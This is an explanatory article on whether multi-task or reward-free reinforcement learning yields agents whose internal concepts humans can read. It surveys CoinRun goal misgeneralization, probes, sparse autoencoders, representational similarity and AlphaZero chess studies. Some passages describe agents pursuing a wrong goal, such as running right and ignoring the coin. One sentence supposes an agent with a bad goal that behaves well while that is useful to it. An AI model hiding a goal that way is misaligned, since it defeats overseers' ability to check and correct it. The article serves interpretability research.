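# Does training on many tasks, or without reward, make an agent's internal concepts easier for humans to understand?

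## The kinds of training being compared

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in a world, usually a simulated one, and receives a number that scores how things are going. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that its later actions earn higher scores. When the program is a neural network, training rather than a programmer determines what it detects and keeps track of, and the result is a large set of unlabeled numbers.

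People would like to understand the numbers inside a network, and some hope that broad training will help. A network trained on many tasks, or on no particular task, might represent the world more as people do than a network trained to raise a single score. Whether it does is an open question, and it is hard to answer because "broad training" covers several quite different procedures.

### An agent and what is inside it

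One example is CoinRun, a small video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

The *agent* is the program that controls the character. The *environment* is everything else, including the level, the physics and the monsters. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent holds an internal state, and its *policy* turns that state into an action. The environment then returns an observation, which the agent uses to update its state. In CoinRun, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the policy is the rule that chooses an action, such as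 "jump" or "run right", based on that picture.

The *reward* is the number that comes back at each step, and in CoinRun it is nearly always zero. An agent that looked only at the next reward would have nothing to go on until it stood beside the coin. Many agents therefore also learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward lies ahead from the present situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the line between immediate performance (reward) and performance in the long run (value). In symbols, the return from time *t* is

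G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

and the value of a state is the return to expect from it under the current policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Cobbe and colleagues set it at 0.999. A coin worth 10 points that lies 200 steps away is then worth 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 8.2, and a one-in-four chance of dying on the way brings the value down to about 6.1.

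The network's layers turn the picture into a choice of button, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's *representation* of that input. A *concept* is a property of a situation that a human can name or learn to recognise, such as "a monster is just ahead" in CoinRun or "the king is in check" in chess. A representation is *legible* to the extent that people can find its content, name it and use it to predict what the agent will do. There are several ways to measure legibility, and they can give different results.

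### Four kinds of training

The narrowest kind of training uses one reward in one environment. A CoinRun agent trained this way would play the same level, or the same few levels, repeatedly. Its only reward comes from reaching the coin, so it can succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Cobbe and colleagues criticized the common benchmarks of the time for training and testing agents on the same environments, which hides this memorization. They observed that agents that have mastered ten levels of a game often fail catastrophically on the eleventh.

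CoinRun provides a broader kind of training, with one reward across many varied environments. A generator makes each level from a random seed, so an agent can meet a new level in every episode, while the coin remains the only source of reward. Training now maximizes the average reward over all those levels, so a trick that works in just one of them adds almost nothing. (Murphy calls this setting a contextual decision process, in which a hidden parameter, here the seed, fixes the conditions of each episode.) Avoiding overfitting takes a surprising number of levels. The basic network in the CoinRun study overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeably even with 16,000. It did best with an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million.

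Both of these are *single-reward training*, since one fixed reward function defines success throughout.

*Multi-task training* trains one network on several tasks or goals. A CoinRun version might add an input that names the target for the episode, such as the coin or the highest ledge, and reward the agent for reaching it. Training on several rewards then adjusts the same weights, and each task that uses a feature reinforces it. Murphy distinguishes goal-conditioned learning, where the world stays the same and only the target changes, from multi-task learning proper, where each task can have its own dynamics as well as its own reward. An agent with fifty targets in one maze and an agent that plays fifty different games are both trained on many tasks, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to learn similar representations.

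*Reward-free pretraining*, also known as unsupervised or reward-agnostic reinforcement learning, drops the task reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes an agent that interacts with an environment without access to any reward function, to prepare for tasks not yet specified. The network still needs a training signal, and *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts the substitutes into curiosity, the discovery of distinct skills, and coverage of as many situations as possible. A curious CoinRun agent, for instance, would earn reward for reaching screens it had predicted wrongly, whether or not it collected the coin.

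Agents that first train without reward usually learn in two phases. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes a long phase with no reward function, then a much shorter one in which reward functions specify the task. Some agents don't need the second phase of learning. A *behavioral foundation model*, as *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it, trains on reward-free data and can then immediately output approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the idea to humanoid control, but its training also pulls the agent's movements towards motion-capture recordings, so humans still influence what it learns. The approach is new, and *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has yet to establish a counterpart to the unsupervised pretraining that vision and language models rely on.

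*Task-general pretraining* covers both multi-task training and reward-free pretraining. It excludes training on varied levels under one reward, because that can teach an agent about only the features that vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on procedurally generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, against a wall. When the coin was moved, the agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents ignore it much less often. A DeepMind replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the range of coin positions instead, and an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

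### Why anyone wants to look inside

Nobody watching those agents in training could have seen the problem, because "get the coin" and "run right" lead to the same moves as long as the coin is at the right. The reward was not at fault, since it gave 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

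The value function had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the one that guided the agent's behaviour. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. To see whether the agents followed these estimates, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there, but the agents ran through the wall all 114 times they reached it.

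The clearest reason to want agents that humans can understand is to check what an agent is pursuing before it meets a situation in which a wrong goal would matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why behavioural tests are not enough for this. An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour is useful to it. The worry extends to the largest systems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that outsiders are right to be alarmed.

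In at least one small case, researchers could read an agent's goal from its internal activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied another of Langosco's agents, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. About halfway through the mouse's network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and eleven of them tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those eleven channels with activations from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

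A competing approach predicts an agent's goals from its training history, without examining its internals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, many of them on one target and then another, and afterwards offered them pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour, and preferences for the first target's features persisted after training on the next. A simple model of how such preferences build up predicted them well from the training sequence alone. This works in a toy world where the experimenters chose every object and recorded every stage of training. For an agent with a longer and messier history, it seems a weaker substitute for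 examining the internals.

A more ambitious motive than catching faults is to learn from the model itself. In *microscope AI*, people train a model and then study its internals instead of putting it to work. Chris Olah, who researches the internals of neural networks, proposed the idea, and Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 essay, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, cautioning that the essay gives his own reading of Olah. Olah put auditing first among the benefits of interpretability. Developers would inspect a model before deployment and, if it had learned a dangerous proxy, discard it and try again. Microscope AI was less likely to succeed. It is appealing because a model that people only study takes no actions in the world, but Olah conceded that agents will probably be more useful to most of the people building AI.

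Using a trained model as a "microscope", by studying its internals to learn about the world, has already worked on a small scale. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined how a model of human DNA chemistry detected Alzheimer's disease from blood samples and found a new class of biomarker, based on how the DNA in blood breaks into fragments. A simple classifier built on that finding generalised better to an independent group of patients than the previously reported kinds of biomarker. The DNA model is not a reinforcement-learning agent, and Olah's original proposal was also for predictive models, but researchers have since tried something similar with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by reinforcement learning. Someone who wants a model only to study it can choose whichever kind of training makes it most readable, so comparing them has a practical use.

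### Three questions in one

The case for training on many tasks starts from failures like the one in CoinRun, where an agent can succeed by always running right until the coin is moved. Each further demand on the agent rules out another shortcut. With enough demands, the simplest way to meet them all may be to track objects, where they are and how they affect one another. People divide up the same scene in roughly this way, and they also have to manage many tasks with one limited brain. On this view, human concepts are useful across many tasks, and agents with sufficiently broad training will learn them too.

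According to the rival view, training on more tasks only adds knowledge. The agent has more to keep track of, but none of the four training signals encourages it to store that information in a way a person could follow. The network might handle the extra tasks by learning more features that no human has named. A broadly trained agent would then be harder to interpret than a narrowly trained one, if only because it has more features to interpret.

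According to Hubinger, Olah found that more powerful image networks tend to have crisper and more interpretable concepts than weaker ones, and expected this trend to continue up to about human-level performance, after which concepts would stay crisp but become alien to humans. Either side can therefore cite Olah. But his expectation is a conjecture based on networks trained to sort photographs into categories chosen by people, and it concerns how capable a network is, not how broadly it was trained.

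Much of the disagreement comes from treating "the agent has human concepts" as one claim when it contains three.

Changing how an agent is trained can change what information its activations must contain. A CoinRun agent can score perfectly without encoding the coin if the coin is always in the same place, but not if the coin's position varies.

A network that steers a mouse through a maze and a language model that navigates a grid both stored their goal's location, but neither stored it in a form that is simple to read. The mouse network held the cheese's location in eleven channels. Moving the cheese still redirected the mouse better than editing all eleven, so the location was probably stored elsewhere too. Arghal and colleagues could approximately recover the language model's own position and its goal's from its activations. These positions were encoded non-linearly, so a weighted sum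 of activations would not fully recover them.

A clean feature may still not match a human concept. Suppose that activity along one direction in a CoinRun agent's activations rose exactly when a jump begun in the next four frames would clear both the pit and the monster behind it. The feature would be clean and useful, but no player has a word for it. Perhaps a person could learn to spot it with practice, in which case it would count as a human concept.

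## What it means for a representation to be legible

Researchers may call a network's representation interpretable based on whether they can predict a named concept from its activations, whether single features match single concepts, whether people say the features seem meaningful, whether the network's pattern of similarities resembles human judgements of similarity, or whether a person can learn a concept taken from the network. These measures can give different results, so the claim that broad training makes agents more legible means little without a specified measure.

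### Predicting a concept from the activations

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare a *linear probe* to a thermometer that takes readings inside a network without disturbing it. To probe a CoinRun agent for "a monster is just ahead", a researcher would freeze the agent, run thousands of screens through it, record the activations at one layer and label each screen by hand or by program. The probe then learns weights *w* and an offset *b* so that

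ĉ = w · a + b

comes close to the label, where *a* is the list of activations and ĉ is the prediction. (For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes ĉ into a probability.) The score is the probe's accuracy on screens held back from its training.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a chess agent and defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. "The player has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" gives a score. Somebody has to write each function first, so a probe can only detect concepts that people already have.

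A probe's high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the screen or the chessboard already contains the answer. A network's layers can lose information about the input but never add any. They can, however, put it into a form that a probe, which is deliberately simple, can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of digits from an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time.

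One control is therefore to train the same probe on the raw input. If the probe does as well there, the network has not made the concept easier to read. A stricter control uses an untrained copy of the network, since even random layers can make a concept easier to read. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Without this control, an experimenter would have credited training with that improvement.

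A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probes again to predict these tags. A probe can only get the random tags right by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success showed much less about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural one. Shrinking the neural probe's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

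Selectivity can reverse a ranking, which matters when comparing two agents. The language model's first layer scored higher than its second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer scored 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer was more accurate because it made it easier to identify the word and look up its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that their control is a trivial exercise in memory, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control.

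A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes non-linear probes that recovered grammatical structure in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes. The grid-navigating language model is a similar case.

### Whether the agent uses what the probe finds

Suppose a probe predicts the coin's position from the activations of a CoinRun agent that has only ever seen coins against the right-hand wall. The probe may be reading the wall's position instead. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies a robot-control model, distinguishes two levels of decodability. A signal is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it on inputs like those the probe was trained on. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the experimenter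 changes the parts of the input on which the concept depends. Moving the coin away from the wall would test for strong decodability. Neither level establishes *steerability*, which requires that the model use the signal to choose its actions.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe how its behaviour changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises a method from Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction that a probe relied on, removed it from a language model's activations and measured how far performance fell. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is to the task.

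Within a single network, the activations that a probe can decode can differ from those that affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects and gives its answer from a summary position. Before the final layers, a probe could read a reasonably accurate count at that position, but replacing the activations there did not change the answer. In the early layers, the activations for individual objects affected the answer, although probes could extract little about the total.

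Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but an intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. The maze-solving mouse's network probably did this with the location of the cheese.

### One concept per neuron, and what a rotation does to it

A representation would be easier to read if each neuron stood for one concept, because a person could then write down what each neuron responds to without training a probe. Probe results reveal little about whether a representation is organized this way.

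Take a layer with two neurons in which neuron 1 has the value 1 when a monster is ahead and neuron 2 has the value 1 when a pit is ahead. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. With *m* for the monster and *p* for the pit, the new values are

n₁ = (m + p)/√2 and n₂ = (p − m)/√2

| Monster ahead | Pit ahead | Neuron 1, before → after | Neuron 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
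| yes | no | 1 → 0.71 | 0 → −0.71 |
| no | yes | 0 → 0.71 | 1 → 0.71 |
| yes | yes | 1 → 1.41 | 1 → 0 |

A linear probe can still recover the monster signal m and the pit signal p, because m = (n₁ − n₂)/√2 and p = (n₁ + n₂)/√2. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the agent behaves exactly as before. But neuron 1 now responds to either danger, and neuron 2 is positive for a pit alone, negative for a monster alone, and zero when both are present.

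The usual score for a match between a feature and a concept is *precision*, the probability that the concept holds when the feature is active. Here a neuron counts as active when its value is above zero, and the four rows are equally common. Before the rotation, both neurons have a precision of 1. Afterwards, neuron 1 is active in three rows and a monster is present in two of them, so its precision for "monster" is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for guessing "monster" every time. Neuron 2 still has a precision of 1 for "pit", but it is inactive whenever a pit and a monster are both present. Precision should therefore be reported with *recall*, the probability that the feature is active when the concept holds.

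Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, performed the rotation on a real network. They took a layer of 256 units from a network that classified images of places, and compared each unit with a large collection of labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a label if the image regions where it was most active overlapped with the regions carrying that label by more than 4% of the area the two covered together, which is a low threshold. A random rotation of the layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80% but did not change the layer's ability to tell places apart.

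Something about training had therefore aligned the concepts with the neurons, although success at the task did not require it. Different kinds of training may well differ in how much they do this. For example, some reward-free objectives give a representation and its rotated copy the same score. Alignment can also affect probe results. McGrath and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of their probes' weights, which favours probes that use only a few neurons. Spreading a one-neuron concept evenly over all 16,384 activations in an AlphaZero layer would multiply that sum by 128, so this type of probe partly measures alignment with neurons as well as decodability.

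### Sparse autoencoders as an instrument

A concept that no neuron represents cleanly may still have a direction of its own. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that searches for such directions without labels. It turns an activation list *a* into a longer list of features *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *a* from them:

z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e), â = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ z_j, the reconstruction error plus a penalty for every active feature. Ideally, this loss is lowest when the SAE uses one feature for each concept. An SAE's features need not align with individual neurons, so in principle it could undo the rotation above if monsters and pits were rare enough.

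Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on an agent that learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules and has to infer the rule from which moves the game accepts. For each concept, the team selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8. On average, at least one of the features selected for a shape was active in 78.5% of the decisions where the agent chose that shape. For buckets, the figure was 100%.

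The result for buckets is weaker than it looks. The bucket concept held only 51% of the time when any of the selected features was active, because each feature added its own false positives. The bucket is also part of the agent's action, and the SAE's training included an extra term for predicting those actions, which would favour such features.

Two works from 2026 raise a more basic doubt about whether good SAE scores show that an SAE has found anything real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.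 If training on many tasks adds rarely active features, an SAE may miss most of them and make the broadly trained agent look simpler than it is.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models. They restricted the training of some SAEs by fixing their directions or activation patterns at random values, or by letting the directions move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability ratings (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and no worse on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A high score on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

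*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard benchmark suite and found that two of its six quality measures failed basic checks. Scores on both got worse as SAEs trained for longer, and one measure ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known answers, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets and limits the probe to a few features, though even this had difficulty separating variants of one design. Chanin also cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is trained again from a different random start. All this evidence comes from language models and artificial data, but a study that compares two game-playing agents by counting their interpretable SAE features has the same problem. It should at least repeat the count with several random starts and with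 a randomized SAE.

### Asking people what a feature means

Labels written in advance cannot cover everything, so many studies show people the inputs that most activate a feature and ask whether they have something in common. The score is the share of features that raters call meaningful, or the share for which they accept a proposed description. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highlighted images per unit. In the network's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. Raters have also scored features of CoinRun agents this way.

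The weakness of labelling a concept from a few hand-picked examples is that people are good at finding a theme in them. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, reduced the similarities between an image network's representations to 70 dimensions, and people's similarity judgements to 68. Many of the network's dimensions looked interpretable, with labels such as "food-related" or "round", and artificial images generated to maximise a dimension tended to fit its label. But the two sets differed substantially, with the human dimensions mostly describing what things are and the network's describing how things look much more often. A rater who sees only the top examples for "food-related" cannot tell that the network and a person rank the remaining images differently.

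### Similar to humans, or similar to another network

Another approach is to compare which things a network and a person treat as similar, without examining individual features. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses a large set of human answers to a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. The network's choice is the image left over after its activations are used to find the most similar pair. The score is how often the network and the human agree. Guessing gives 33.3%, and the ceiling is about 67% because people disagree with one another. A related method, *representational similarity analysis*, lists the similarity of every pair of inputs for the network and for people, then correlates the two lists.

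Muttenthaler and colleagues found that network size and architecture had almost no effect on how well a network's similarities between images agreed with people's, whereas training data and objective had a large effect. A learned linear transformation of the activations also improved the agreement considerably, even on images not used to train it. A pure rotation would not change the similarities, so the improvement must have come from stretching some directions and shrinking others. The activations therefore already contained much of the information people use, but gave it the wrong weight.

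Rotation doesn't change this measure, so it gives the tidy pair of neurons and the scrambled pair the same score. It also gives only one number for the whole representation, which doesn't show which dimensions match. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), a language model's ratings of meaning predicted the shared brain activity of speakers and listeners about as well as human ratings did, but the dimensions of meaning that produced the match were different for the model than for humans.

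*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) makes the same kind of comparison between two networks. Run the same *n* inputs through both, put the activations in matrices X and Y with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to computing the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network and measuring how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating one network's activations or multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing, so the two neurons in the example have a CKA of exactly 1 with their rotated copies. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because two training runs that differ only in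 their random start have no reason to put the same content on the same neurons.

CKA can be misleadingly high or low. When there are far more neurons than inputs, it approaches 1 even for random activations, because every pair of inputs looks about equally dissimilar in both representations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a demonstration by Davari and colleagues in which moving a single input's activations reduced the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero.

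A high CKA between two agents does not show that people can understand their representations. Two CoinRun agents that both track the end wall and ignore the coin could match almost perfectly. Still, the dimensions that many networks share may be closer to human concepts than the ones few share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the image similarities from 162 vision networks into dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other networks. Raters could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Networks with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The team notes that its networks were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, which may partly explain why they converge on human categories.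 It is unclear whether agents trained on game rewards would also converge on them.

### Teaching the concept to a person

The most demanding measure is whether a person can learn the concept and then use it. An experimenter picks situations in which a feature is strongly active and others in which it isn't, lets someone study them, then tests that person on new situations. The score is how much better that person predicts either the feature or the agent's next move than people who studied randomly chosen situations. Researchers have tried a version of this with chess grandmasters.

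Teaching a concept to a person doesn't require an existing word for it, whereas probes and labelled datasets do. But teaching is slow, and the result depends on the pupil and the examples as well as on the network. A pupil may fail only because the lesson was too short, or pass by learning a different cue that usually accompanies the feature. The test should therefore include cases where the cue appears without the feature, or the feature without the cue.

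A probe could decode the imagined CoinRun feature for jumps that would clear both the pit and the monster, once somebody has written a program to label the screens. If an experimenter switched the feature off and the agent stopped jumping, that would be good evidence that the agent uses it. But a player understands the feature only when they can look at an unfamiliar screen and say whether the agent is about to jump.

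## Human concepts in agents trained to win a single game

An agent trained on a single reward can learn many human concepts, so broad training helps only if it improves on this. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at chess without training on human games.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a chess position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result. The search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations before the program moves.

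Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself, and an algorithm adjusts the network to predict which moves the search preferred and how each game ended. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so learning to predict the search's choices improves the network, which in turn improves the search. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, each on 4,096 positions.

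AlphaZero is trained on a single reward, the result of the game. But it gets far more feedback than a CoinRun agent, because it also learns from the weight its search gives each move in every position it trains on. Its input is also tidier than a screen image, with a separate 8-by-8 grid for each type of piece on each side.

### Which chess concepts the probes could read

Chess suits probing because programmers have already written many human concepts as code. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, scores a position using separate terms for features such as material (which pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues used these terms as concepts and wrote 116 more, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king. They computed the concepts for positions from 100,000 human games and trained a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers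 and at many points in training.

For numerical concepts, the probe's score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, which means a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board, on an untrained network and on random labels.

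| Concept | How well a linear probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen | High accuracy |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Relatively low, with a peak in an early block |
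| Stockfish's score for material | Falls in the later blocks after 100,000 steps |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low even at its peak |
| Number of pieces each side has | Easy to read, even from the raw board |

Probes for many of the concepts scored low on both the raw board and the untrained network, so training must have made those concepts easier to read. The checkmate probe needs information about what the opponent could do next, so its result suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without help from the search.

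The low scores are harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues found that low-scoring concepts disproportionately involved pawns. They suggest that using probes that favour few neurons lowered these scores, because there are so many pawns on the board. Stockfish's threat score combines the threats on the board, weighting each by how much it matters. AlphaZero could detect the same threats but weigh them differently, which would lower the probe's score for this concept. The high scores for specific threats fit this explanation.

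The team also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for the capture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest. The network had apparently learned a measure of who is winning that suited AlphaZero's search.

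### When the concepts appear, and whether they appear again

Many concepts remained hard to read until about 32,000 training steps and then quickly became easier to read. Within the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off.

AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it went from choosing opening moves almost at random to preferring the ones that people play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between versions of the program before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the version at 32,000, which won all 100 of their games, had a solid one. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment is useful because it relies on the program's moves rather than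 on probes.

A second training run from a different random start gave very similar probe results, but move preferences were less consistent across runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues found that the fully trained networks from four runs gave one of these replies, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. No one could have predicted which reply a network preferred just from knowing that it had the usual chess concepts.

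### Whether AlphaZero's judgement follows human concepts

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. To see how human concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement, the team tried to predict its value output from the concepts alone, without looking at its activations:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each *c* is the value of one concept in the position, each *w* is a learned weight, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1.

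"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By about 128,000 training steps, the weights on the pieces had settled near the values that beginners learn, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine. AlphaZero learned these values from the results of its own games.

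The team then used six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material and space had weights distinguishable from zero by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from about 32,000, when probes also began to detect many concepts well. The sixth term, imbalance, ended with a weight close to zero. Probes could detect it in the early blocks but not in the last one, so both methods indicate that it contributes little to the final evaluation.

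This regression still shows only a correlation. A network could reach similar judgements without using human concepts, and those concepts would predict its output just as well. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain why it is difficult in chess to change one concept and watch the result. Suppose that a queen is under attack but also shields its king from check. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king, so an experimenter can't remove the threat to the queen without adding a check on the king. Editing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

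They also note that no particular r² marks the point at which a network "has" a concept, and that their concepts mostly describe what happens in the first half of the network. When they broke each block's activations into 36 components without using labels, some components were easy to interpret, such as one that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most components in the later blocks remained unexplained.

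Researchers have looked for human concepts in other board-game agents. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game where players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The paper tested for concepts that new players learn, such as the "bridge", a pair of stones that the opponent cannot easily separate. Tomlin, He and Klein studied Go agents, using concepts drawn from written commentary on the game.

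### Human concepts in deeper layers

If human concepts explain the early layers best, the later layers may contain something less familiar to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) argues for this view, using a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained that network by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. It learned to imitate the moves and values that the chess engine Stockfish 16 supplied for 10 million games, and it reached grandmaster level at fast chess without search.

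Lomasov and colleagues used expert-chosen positions that illustrate six strategic ideas, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is firmly established in enemy territory). Probes trained on layers 2 and 5 recognised the ideas with up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the network's representations become more alien as they become more useful for choosing moves.

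There are less dramatic explanations for this large drop. A late layer might drop a concept after using it to compute something else, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lomasov and colleagues also trained a small neural network as a probe on the activations for the entire input. It did worse than the linear probes even in the early layers, so its failure in the later ones is weak evidence about what they contain.

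The high scores in the early layers are also open to question, because the study reports no controls using the raw input or an untrained network. The linear probes read the activations as the network assesses its chosen move. Two of the six ideas are "advancement of the a, b and c pawns" and "advancement of the f, g and h pawns". If the chosen move pushes the a-pawn, a probe could answer correctly from the move alone. A probe given only the move would show how much of the 85% this explains.

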